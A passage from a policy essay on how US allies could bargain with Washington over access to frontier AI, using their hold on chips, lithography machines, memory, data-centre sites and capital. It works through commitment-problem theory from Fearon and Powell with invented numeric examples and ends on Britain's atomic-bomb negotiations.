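Of all the levers, Taiwan's would hurt most quickly and is probably eroding fastest. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market by revenue in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and GlobalFoundries, an American company, had 3.2 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include older and simpler chips, so TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is almost certainly higher. If Taiwan stopped exporting the most advanced chips, the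 United States would soon be close to the situation in the bottom row of the table above, except for what TSMC makes in Arizona.

TSMC's production in Arizona is growing fast. Its first factory there, which uses a 4-nanometre process, is increasing production and contributing to profits (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). In October 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company had finished building the second factory and was installing machines, with volume production due from the third quarter of 2027 (UDN, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). TSMC plans to start moving machines into the third in September 2027 and is preparing the site of a fourth. In July 2026 it committed another $100 billion for at least four more factories using 2-nanometre technology, along with advanced packaging plants. James (2026), in *TSMC commits another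 $100 billion to Arizona*, puts its total American commitment at $265 billion.

TSMC is also getting faster at building abroad. Early construction in Arizona took up to three years, but Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, puts the current time at four or five quarters. It adds that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below could be in the United States by 2030. An unsigned compilation by Closelooknet (2026) projects that the United States will have 20 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity by then and Taiwan 55 percent, but it defines leading-edge chips much more broadly. Neither source is strong, though both project a large American share by 2030 and a larger one for Taiwan.

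In Vernon's terms, TSMC is the mining company and the United States is the host. TSMC can't take its Arizona factories home once it has built them. If Taiwan ordered TSMC to stop supplying American customers, Washington could try to keep the factories running with the staff already there. But as long as TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, the factories would need help from Taiwan to move to the next process. Washington also has a possible alternative in Intel, which plans to use ASML's newest machines for its 14A process in 2028, according to DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026).

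Every new American chip factory needs lithography machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan, and the AI processors it makes need memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Investment in these factories therefore weakens Taiwan's position but strengthens the position of the other three suppliers for some years.

### What Washington can withhold

Washington has a strong hold over ASML because the company's machines depend on American technology. They use Cymer's light sources and American-designed chips, and another ASML subsidiary, in San Jose, makes the tools that find defects in EUV wafers. ASML also builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The foreign direct product rule, an export rule that covers such foreign-built machines, lets the US Commerce Department stop ASML from selling to particular customers, even from the Netherlands.

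The rule doesn't let the United States force ASML to build or ship anything. If the United States cut off Cymer's light sources in retaliation, it would hold up the machines that American and Taiwanese factories were waiting for. But it could also retaliate in finance or defence, where the Netherlands has much less to threaten in return. Dylan thinks a Dutch stoppage would be mutually assured destruction at best.

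The dispute over ASML's sales to China is the closest thing to a test. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' exports to China and asked its allies to follow. It accepted the lost sales first partly to win over the Dutch, who agreed in January 2023 to limit sales of advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch published their rules that June, but ASML could keep shipping under licence until January 2024, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to less advanced ASML machines, and the Dutch adopted matching rules eleven months later.

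Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments and concluded that Dutch leverage played a smaller part than it first appears in winning an American concession and an extra year of sales. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington discovered how many machines were going to China. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. The main reason they gave was that the Biden administration valued its alliances.

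American officials may prefer not to recall being under pressure. The Dutch were also resisting a demand, which is easier than carrying out a threat to withhold EUV machines, and those machines have become scarcer since. Still, if ASML gave the Dutch government much power over Washington, someone on the American side should have worried about it. An administration that cared less about alliances would have had less reason to wait.

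Washington's leverage may also weaken. Some of the officials worried that if the United States used the rule, allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts.

South Korea and Taiwan are probably more exposed than the Netherlands. Both depend on the United States for their security, and American companies buy much of their most advanced output. If Seoul stopped HBM exports, Nvidia couldn't replace them, but SK Hynix would lose a large part of its market. Japan also relies on American protection, although its chemicals probably contain less American technology that Washington could withhold than ASML's machines do.

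### A handful of years?

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and co-authors accept that the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding supplies. But the authors think the delay would last only the "handful of years" the superpower would need to build a domestic supply chain. Leicht's timescale is similar. He and the podcast host Danny Buerkli discussed why middle powers may have only a low single-digit number of years to act.

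The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues the opposite, that not even Washington can reproduce decades of accumulated learning, however much money or political will it has. The suppliers also improve together. Better lithography makes new chip designs possible, and those designs need faster memory, which Samsung develops, so anyone copying them would have to keep up with all of them at once.

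Sales figures for 2026 fit this second view. ASML delivered 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to make about 65 in 2026, and its plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. It still expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to place orders for 2030. Buyers already wait more than a year for a machine, and ASML won't finish the first phase of its second Dutch site until 2029, according to cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an*. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025. The share was higher again by mid-2026.

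But a company's market share is a poor guide to where its factories are. When TSMC opens a plant in Arizona, its share of the world market rises while Taiwan's leverage falls. Rising demand also gives TSMC the customers and the money to build there. TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan too, with another 3-nanometre factory due in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Taiwan should therefore remain important for several years after the United States has a substantial supply of its own.

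On this evidence, "a handful of years" is about right for fabrication and possible for memory, but it looks much too short for EUV machines unless AI greatly speeds up engineering. If AI systems could automate AI research, as Amadori and co-authors assume, they might well help an American company copy ASML. But ASML would have similar tools, at least while the Dutch kept frontier access, and any copier would still have to build and test the physical parts. Meanwhile, ASML plans to release a machine in early 2027 that processes 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 now. Kobrin's manufacturers kept their bargaining power by improving their products in this way.

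The main weakness of the Dutch position is that a cut-off would take effect slowly. If the United States were a year away from a decisive advantage, withholding new lithography machines would reduce its compute too late to matter, even if nobody could replace ASML before 2040. Withholding Taiwan's processors and South Korea's memory would have an effect much sooner, but both countries are likely to lose their leverage earlier than the Netherlands. The Dutch can therefore safely wait longer than Taiwan only if they expect AI to develop slowly enough for the United States to need several more generations of chip factories.

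The table ranks the levers by how quickly they erode, fastest first. The dates are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that AI does not suddenly speed up engineering.

| Lever | When a cut-off would hurt | Main American alternative | Likely erosion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication (Taiwan) | Within weeks or months | TSMC's Arizona plants; Intel | Under way; large by 2030 | Medium |
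| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | Within months | Micron, if it can add enough capacity | Gradual from 2027; incomplete by 2030 | Low to medium |
| Materials and some tools (Japan) | Weeks or months for materials; longer for tools | New chemical suppliers; American toolmakers | Uneven, over several years | Low |
| EUV machines and mirrors (Netherlands, Germany) | After a year or more; sooner if servicing stops | None at present | Slow; probably lasts into the 2030s | Medium on the ranking, low on the date |

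## How fast other leverage erodes: markets, sites, capital and the option of turning to China

Britain and Canada control none of the chokepoints in that table, and the Dutch government might want a threat that takes effect sooner than withholding lithography machines. Allies have other things to give or withhold. They buy American AI services, offer sites and electricity for data centres, invest in AI companies, supply researchers and support the United States abroad. They could also get their AI from China or use models that anyone can download.

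Customers, sites and money matter mostly to American AI companies. The US government decides whether foreigners may use a model, and it cares more about military and diplomatic support. An ally whose only leverage is over Anthropic therefore needs Anthropic to persuade the US government, and a foreign customer can make that harder. Tom Reed, interviewing Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the June order was issued partly because Anthropic had given its Mythos model to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had ties to China.

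### Customers and market rules

A buyer has leverage if losing its business would hurt the seller. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, so all other countries together provided a little over a third, or about $1.6 billion.

Nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's model, came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million in 2025, compared with $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage. India, reportedly Anthropic's second-largest market, had 7.2 percent of Claude's use, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic plans to hire in India as Claude AI demand surges* (2025). Anthropic could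 probably do without the business of almost any single middle power, though losing the whole EU would hurt more.

The EU can also set conditions for selling in its market, and Brookings notes that doing so has changed how large American technology companies behave. Its public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Most of that is unrelated to AI, but even 1 percent would be €20 billion, more than Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri proposes that a group of middle powers admit AI companies only if they build data centres locally, share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and train local engineers. The EU's own plans are milder. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would have public bodies consider more than price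 when they buy AI, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change much of what they buy.

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that buyers have much less leverage over AI companies than they had over software companies. Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, so the maker wants every customer it can get. But each answer from an AI model uses scarce chips. Suppose a Dutch bank that pays $100 a month cancels. A software company would lose nearly all of the $100. An AI company with a queue of customers could sell the same computing time to someone else for, say, $95, and lose only $5.

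Leicht doesn't expect greater efficiency to solve this. The newest model keeps getting more expensive to run even as last year's gets cheaper, and he thinks firms and governments will need the newest to keep up with competitors and attackers. He also expects American customers to get priority. The GAIN Act, a proposal in Washington, would have given Americans first refusal on American chips, and a similar rule could cover AI services.

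Computing capacity is so short that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a direct rival, up to $120.5 billion for it on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Existing customers could also absorb a great deal of new capacity. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a typical group of them was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A company that can grow this fast in its existing markets has little reason to make concessions to enter a new country.

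But customers have become profitable to serve. Anthropic's computing costs, including the cost of developing new models, fell from 201 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later. If the company had spare chips, it would gain from almost any customer willing to pay, so Leicht's argument holds only while the chip shortage lasts.

The shortage could end sooner than the buyers' critics expect, because AI companies must book capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, quotes a report that the company must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from more than 100 percent in the second.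 If demand fell well short of the capacity it had booked, foreign customers would become valuable again. Buyers' leverage may therefore be near a low point now and rise later, the opposite of what the closing-window argument predicts.

Davidson takes a more favourable view of buyers in his Forethought essay, where he says a bigger market brings AI companies more customers and higher prices. He and Leicht may both be right. When chips are short, every additional bidder pushes up the price, so Anthropic would oppose a ban on all foreign sales, but it wouldn't concede much to keep any one bidder.

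Regulatory leverage seems likely to weaken more steadily, as the threat to exclude American models becomes more painful to carry out. Brookings expects switching suppliers to become harder as data build up inside proprietary systems and workers learn skills specific to one platform. Davidson hopes that heavy use will protect allies, because a company would lose more revenue by cutting them off. That protection is weak during a shortage, when the company can sell the capacity to others but a hospital can't easily replace the model. The EU probably has a few years left to write its conditions into contracts.

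### Sites and energy

The shortage that weakens buyers helps countries with spare electricity and land. AI companies want data centres quickly, and Leicht told Reed that 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for a big one. He thinks a country that could host a gigawatt within one to two years would have a lot to offer, but one that needed four years would not. The companies also have political reasons to build abroad. Americans who live near proposed data centres may oppose them, and a company with all its chips in one country depends on one government. Davidson thinks foreign data centres would give a company more bargaining power with the US government, which threatened Anthropic after it refused to let its models be used for legal mass surveillance.

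So far hosts have obtained less than this suggests. Chatham House presented the United Arab Emirates' deal as a success, but Leicht thinks the Emirates could not ask for much because it was hard enough to persuade the US government to allow the chip exports. In Norway, OpenAI partly withdrew from its Stargate data-centre project, which has become a Microsoft site. Leicht says the Norwegian negotiations had the beginnings of an exchange of sites for access, but they took place before governments saw an urgent need for guarantees. He knows of no existing deal that contains such a guarantee.

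Britain fared worse. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States that covered data centres, among other things. This tied its sites to a wider relationship in which Washington could ask for more, and in December 2025 the Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations. OpenAI then backed away from its part of the plan, citing copyright rules and high energy prices.

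Washington can also stop a site from being useful by withholding advanced chips. Anthropic warned investors that future export controls on these chips could limit where it builds, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Security is another obstacle, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run a copy. Leicht says many countries have not begun to think about how to protect data centres well enough to hold the best models.

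Europe is slow by his benchmark. The EU announced its programme of AI "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres, in February 2025 and opened the tender in July 2026. It expects the first to start operating around mid-2028, by which time companies that need chips in 2027 will have gone elsewhere.

A country that already hosts a data centre may gain leverage over the centre's owner for some years, as the obsolescing bargain predicts. One still hoping to attract a data centre probably has two or three years before enough capacity comes online to make its offer ordinary, though this is uncertain because demand for computing has repeatedly outrun supply. A glut of capacity would help allied buyers but hurt allied hosts, so a country with good sites and few customers has more reason to hurry than one with many customers and no spare power.

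### Money and researchers

Allied investors have provided a substantial part of the money behind American AI. Japan's SoftBank committed $30 billion to the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in a round completed by April 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. Only Amazon committed more. But SoftBank is a private company that invests for a return, so the Japanese government would have to persuade it to ask for something on Japan's behalf. And like Vernon's mining company, SoftBank can withhold only its next investment once it has paid.

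That next investment is becoming easier to replace. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It also made an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Its computing commitments far exceed its cash, and Outlook Business reports that OpenAI does not expect positive cash flow until 2029, so both companies may want much more money. But once they list their shares, they can raise it from investors who ask for no political favours.

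Davidson suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars after these companies go public, in return for guarantees of access. A government would have to negotiate those guarantees directly with the company, over a very large sum, because buying shares on a stock exchange would not bring them. Buying shares would not bring control of Anthropic either, because a single share held on behalf of the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. A government would be in the strongest position while the company still found that sum hard to raise elsewhere, and for Anthropic that time may already have passed. A sovereign fund can still add money to a wider offer, as the Emirates did.

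American investors can also remove an ally's leverage by buying the companies that provide it. Leicht's example is Prometheus, a company linked to Jeff Bezos that might buy manufacturers and redeploy them once AI improves. A German family might sell a specialised factory for several times its present value without knowing what it could be worth in an economy full of capable AI. Leicht therefore wants governments to screen such purchases now.

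Researchers are harder still for a government to use as leverage. Suri estimates that the United States and China have nearly 70 percent of the world's top AI researchers, which leaves a substantial minority elsewhere. Anthropic clearly values foreign staff. It told investors that tighter immigration rules could make it harder to recruit, and in 2025 it planned more than 100 jobs in Dublin, London and Zurich. But Canada can't order a Canadian engineer in San Francisco to stop work, only offer her a better job at home. A reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that Google DeepMind is still a British-registered company and suggested that Britain could take it over in an emergency, but many of its researchers could then resign and move to California.

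AI may also replace skilled researchers and engineers. Leicht says coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, already make up much of the talent at leading companies. If they take over more of the research, the companies will compete less for people, and this could happen within a few years. Talent is probably the weakest lever in this section.

### Bases, intelligence and votes

The military and diplomatic support that Davidson would trade for access should keep its value longer than most commercial inputs, because better technology can't easily replace it. AI may help an American company copy a Dutch machine, but it can't give the United States the use of a harbour in Japan. An ally's listening stations, informants and legal powers over its own networks also depend on territory and sovereignty. If AI makes intelligence easier to analyse, the raw intelligence that only an ally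 can collect may become more valuable. AI also can't replace an ally's vote in an international body, since only recognised states can vote there.

Washington seems to care which groups its partners join. Pax Silica is an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure the AI supply chain. In July 2026 China launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters that August, which warned partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. Nobody outside the department knows whether it sent the letter, but the draft suggests that officials value partners' membership.

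An ally that withdraws support from the United States also risks losing the support it receives. If Japan closed American bases, it would lose protection against China, which would probably hurt Japan more than the United States. Leicht warns that Washington could use intelligence sharing or Ukraine to punish Europeans over an unrelated dispute. An ally can therefore more credibly offer new support than threaten to withdraw existing support. For example, it could offer access to a new port or join a disputed American initiative in return for better terms on AI.

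The value of allied support also depends on the rivalry with China. As long as the outcome is in doubt, bases and diplomatic partners could be useful for decades. If the United States gained a decisive advantage, it might need very few of them, and a harbour that had been valuable for eighty years could lose most of its value within a year. Davidson advises middle powers to keep a nuclear second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) so that they would still have some leverage then. Britain and France have such forces, but most of the countries in this debate do not.

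### Turning to China

Davidson thinks none of these levers is enough without an alternative to American AI. If the United States refuses access and an ally has no other source, the ally will keep supplying chips and diplomatic support anyway. He sees China as the only sensible alternative because it is the only other country with AI near the frontier. He concludes that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them the AI access they need for their security.

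The option of turning to China gives allies strong leverage because the United States and China are rivals. As an invented example, suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, including 20 that depend on allied supplies, and China has 60. If the allies stopped supplying the United States, the American lead would shrink from 40 units to 20. If they sent the same 20 units to China, both countries would have 80 and the lead would disappear. For some products, shifting supplies would take years. Belgium gave up this kind of leverage in 1944, when it promised the United States and Britain first refusal on its uranium.

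Still, Davidson overstates the case when he makes China a necessary condition, since an ally can have some leverage without it. South Korea could do serious harm by withholding memory chips even if it sold none to China. It would have to endure the dispute, but older or weaker AI models might be enough for that if the dispute were short. The option of turning to China makes the threat larger and offers a possible replacement for access to frontier AI.

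More seriously, many allies could not make the threat believable. Taiwan can't plausibly seek protection from a country that claims it as its own territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces in part because of China. The Dutch government would also have to deal with the American export rules that apply to ASML's machines. Davidson admits that the idea is far from acceptable to politicians now, though he thinks this may change as they recognise what AI can do. India or a Gulf state could make the threat more convincingly. In AI Frontiers, Leicht cites India as a country that has kept workable relations with China while tying much of its economy to America's.

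Even a believable threat to turn to China could backfire. Brookings expects Washington to respond to a merely independent middle-power project with licence conditions on advanced chips, semiconductor tariffs, tighter rules in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. A promise to arm America's main rival would surely provoke a stronger response. The ally could also lose the access it was trying to protect. Leicht expects that any foreign company wanting the most sensitive American models will have to pass a security check that covers its ties to China. If a government had built up those ties as insurance, its firms might fail the check.

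If the threat to turn to China were too convincing, the ally might also have to carry it out. It would then depend on China, whose government could attach its own conditions and whose companies might fall behind. Leicht describes how a country could choose cheap Chinese AI and later find that restricted American systems had become vital to its security. By then it would have given up the alignment with the United States that might have gained it access to them.

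Smaller steps toward China are more credible. A government could keep buying Chinese models for civilian uses, or refuse to rule out joining a Chinese-led body. These steps would worry Washington less than a shift in chip supplies, but they would show that it has to offer something in return for exclusivity. Turning to China remains a useful option as long as China stays close to the frontier. If the United States pulled far ahead, China would want allied chips more, but the AI it could offer in exchange would be worth less.

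### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models give allies a more modest alternative. Their developers publish the weights, so a government can download a model and run it on its own computers, where nobody can switch it off if a dispute begins. Suri suggests that a bloc of middle powers could threaten to move to such models and to chips based on RISC-V, a chip-design standard that anyone may use. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models. That risk is plausible for customers who don't need the best model, although companies list unlikely risks in a prospectus too.

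How useful it is to turn to China depends on how far open models trail the frontier. In July 2025, Leicht put leading open models such as DeepSeek's roughly half a year behind. In *Cut Off* (2026), he described developers like DeepSeek as six to nine months behind. He and Reed used four months in their later conversation, though Leicht thought a year might be more realistic. These informal estimates vary too widely to show a clear trend.

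Suppose frontier access is worth 100 units a year to the Dutch economy, and an open model six months behind is worth 80. Washington can then demand concessions worth up to 20 units a year before the Dutch would do better with the open model. If the open model falls eighteen months behind and is worth only 40, Washington can demand up to 60.

A lag can also do more harm without getting longer. If AI progress doubled in speed, a six-month lag would leave a country as far behind as a one-year lag does now. The harm also depends on how the model is used. Leicht points out that a new material may take 24 months to reach the market anyway, so a manufacturer might hardly notice a short delay in discovering it. But even a short lag would immediately matter to a bank defending itself against an attacker with a newer model.

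Leicht expects the lag behind American companies to grow. These companies have more compute and can use their best models to develop the next ones. Their competitors have also learned from what they could see of frontier models, sometimes by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. As American companies restrict access to prevent this, competitors will find it harder to know what to copy. Leicht also thinks China might stop publishing its best models if they became too easy to misuse. But competitors have kept up better than many people expected, and American companies will struggle to sell a model widely while hiding what it can do.

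A country that runs a downloaded model still depends partly on both superpowers. Many of the strongest such models come from China, and Brookings expects regulators and insurers to reject Chinese control of systems such as power grids and hospitals, however cheap it is. Running a model also requires chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors that remain subject to American export rules. Brookings therefore suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store advanced chips and keep open models ready as a fallback. This would not give them frontier AI, but a government whose hospitals could keep working for a year after a cut-off could refuse terms it would otherwise have to accept within days.

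## Whether a rising leader can be held to a promise

A government with stored chips and a usable open model can turn down a bad American offer, but it still has to judge what a good one is worth. Suppose Washington promised South Korea twenty years of frontier access in return for memory chips. If the United States no longer needed Korean memory after five years, South Korea would have little left to withhold during the remaining fifteen years of the promise.

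This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side will later have reason to break it. The idea comes from the study of war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end should be able to agree on roughly that outcome and share what they save. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that governments bluff and misjudge each other. Another is that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength, even when both governments know everything about each other.

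In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war rises after the first period and then stays constant. From then on, it will demand the most that the declining state would concede to avoid a war, whatever it promised earlier. The most it can offer in the first period is to demand nothing. Even then, the declining state will attack before the shift happens if the shift is large enough compared with the cost of war.

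The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. That fear can be justified even if the rising state has no bad intentions. Fearon gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If fewer sellers had controlled the Gulf's oil, prices would have risen, whatever Saddam Hussein was planning. Similarly, a friendly American president might drive a harder bargain with the Netherlands in ten years simply because the Dutch would have worse alternatives. An ally therefore learns less than it might hope from asking whether the current administration is trustworthy.

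### Powell's condition

Robert Powell, another political scientist, worked out when such bargaining must fail. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars, lawmaking and wars between states. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes what these models have in common. Two sides are dividing a flow of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the flow. The share each side can lock in changes over time.

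Bargaining breaks down when the declining side gains more by acting now than the rising side can pay it now plus what it can expect later. In simplified notation:

*D* > *T* + *δ*(*F* − *R*)

*D* is what the declining side can secure, now and in the future, by acting at once. *T* is the most the rising side can hand over today. *F* is the total value of all later periods, and *R* is the part of *F* that the rising side could secure for itself once stronger. The rising side would break any promise that left it with less than *R*, so it can credibly offer at most *F* − *R*. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the two sides care about the future.

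Powell also shows that the condition is met when the amount the rising side can lock in grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides gain by cooperating instead of each going its own way. A large shift within a year can exceed the surplus, while the same shift spread over twenty years might not exceed it in any single year. If nothing shifts, the condition is never met, and patient partners can hold each other to their promises by threatening to stop cooperating. This probably explains why ordinary alliances can last for decades on promises that no court would enforce.

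Real shifts in power may be too slow to have this effect. Powell had earlier suggested that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to explain wars in this way. He thinks the direct evidence is strongest in legislatures, where an election can shift power overnight. Rui de Figueiredo studied parties that rarely win office and so have little power to punish opponents who repeal their laws. When these parties do win, they have reason to write laws that are hard to undo, even if the laws work less well. He found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when they expected to lose power. Allies who expect their leverage to last only a few years are in a similar position.

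AI could produce the sudden shifts that economic growth does not. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, one state could gain a decisive advantage very quickly in an intelligence explosion. But the article reports that Fearon himself is sceptical, because he thinks nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His doubts concern military power, but an ally can lose its leverage without any change in the nuclear balance. Powell's condition might therefore hold in an intelligence explosion but fail if American companies replaced allied suppliers one at a time over several years.

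### An invented example

Suppose cooperation between a leader and its allies is worth 100 units in every period. Without a deal, the leader gets 50 and the allies get 20 today, but after a shift in power the leader would get 95 and the allies 2. In each period, the two sides split the surplus from a deal equally.

| | Today | Each period after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperation | 100 | 100 |
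| Leader's share without a deal | 50 | 95 |
| Allies' share without a deal | 20 | 2 |
| Surplus from a deal | 30 | 3 |
| Leader's share with a deal | 65 | 96.5 |
| Allies' share with a deal | 35 | 3.5 |

The allies might also ask the leader to promise them 35 in every later period. But they would know before signing that the leader could gain 31.5 a period by breaking the promise, since it would keep 65 by honoring it and 96.5 by renegotiating.

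Now suppose the allies could prevent the shift for the next ten periods by withholding their supplies today. They would get 20 today and 35 in each of those periods, or 370 in total, ignoring discounting. Without enforcement, the leader would at most give them everything today, worth 100, and 3.5 in each of the next ten periods, or 135 in total. The allies should therefore withhold.

The result doesn't depend on the equal split. Powell's test uses only what each side can guarantee itself. The leader can guarantee itself 95 after the shift, so it could credibly leave the allies 5 instead of 3.5, which raises the best deal to 150. The allies could be sure of only 20 a period after withholding, because they get 35 only if the leader agrees. That lowers their total from withholding to 220, which is still more than the 150 they would get from the deal.

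Both sides lose from this. If someone could enforce a payment of 35 in all eleven periods, the allies would get 385 and the leader 715. When the allies withhold, they get 370 and the leader gets 700. The leader would therefore prefer to bind itself if its allies would otherwise withhold.

The allies' choice depends on how long withholding delays the shift. A two-period delay would yield 90, compared with 107 from the best unenforced deal, while a three-period delay would yield more than the deal. If withholding either prevented the shift for all ten periods or failed completely, the allies would need slightly more than a one-in-four chance of success to prefer it. Retaliation that reduced their payoff by more than 235 would eliminate the gain from withholding.

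An ally that can't withhold for long should still consider when the leader pays. Suppose the leader offers a choice between 35 in every period and 60 today with no promise about the future. Without enforcement, later payments will fall to 3.5 per period under either offer, so the first is worth 70 and the second 95, even though the first looks far bigger.

### Withholding supplies is not fighting

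*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to rival powers and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Middle powers are not going to attack the United States, but most of them can threaten a stoppage instead. Powell means his theory to explain strikes and economic sanctions as well, so the condition still applies, but *D* is likely to be much smaller.

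In Fearon's model, the winner of a war dictates terms in all later periods. A stoppage would have a less lasting effect, because the United States would start looking for other suppliers. Its allies could probably delay the shift in power but not prevent it. An ally whose stoppage would delay the shift by only one or two periods should take the deal, even though it expects the leader to break it.

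When Powell's condition fails to hold, the two sides can reach a bargain without wasting resources on a fight, but the weak allies may still end up with only 3.5. The closing-window argument is mostly about that outcome, and so about who gets what, whereas Fearon and Powell were trying to explain why two sides would waste part of what they could share.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection applies even more strongly to stoppages. Suppose South Korea stopped shipping memory for a year and then resumed in exchange for a new promise. The United States would be just as likely to outgrow its need for Korean memory and would have the same reason to break the new promise. The stoppage would have been worthwhile only if South Korea had obtained something the United States couldn't take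 back.

Stoppages do have one advantage over war, since a government can use them in small amounts and repeat them. If the United States cut Korean firms off from its models in the third year of an agreement, South Korea could hold back part of its fourth-year shipments and release them when access returned. As long as American companies need those shipments, the two countries have something like the stable relationship in which promises can hold without a court to enforce them. The protection ends when the need does, so a twenty-year promise may be effective for only the first five years.

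Supplying the leader also speeds up the shift in power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem using territory, where gaining land improves a state's odds in a later war. Fearon found that the weaker state concedes rather than fights, as long as each transfer changes the odds only slightly. In each round, the other state demands just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between conceding and fighting. These "salami tactics" can continue until the weaker state has almost nothing if land has a large effect on the odds, but they stop at a rough balance if the effect is small.

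War becomes possible when a small transfer causes a sudden jump in power, as when an army gets control of the far side of a mountain range. Powell showed that if war destroys a fixed share of what is at stake, only a big jump makes war certain. If that share is a fifth, the jump would have to raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

Memory chips and lithography machines resemble Fearon's territory, because the leader uses them to get further ahead. If every shipment adds a little to the American lead, South Korea may find that it is always better off selling one more at the right price. It could then lose its influence even though no single sale was an obvious mistake. But if there is a threshold, such as the amount of compute needed to automate AI research, the shipment that takes the United States over it would be worth far more to both sides than the one before.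 South Korea should refuse to sell that shipment at the ordinary price. Since nobody knows where such a threshold lies, or whether it exists, South Korea would have trouble recognising the shipment in time.

### Britain and the bomb

Britain had an early lead in a decisive technology and lost it within about a year. In the summer of 1941, a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the Americans to start a full-scale programme. That October, President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill's government was slow to respond. By July 1942, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to contribute to a merger. In January 1943, the Americans restricted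 the information they would share.

The two leaders restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. They also agreed to share information, though less freely about the large production plants. Britain had to let the president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. Britain would almost certainly have got better terms in 1941, so this part of the story supports the closing-window argument.

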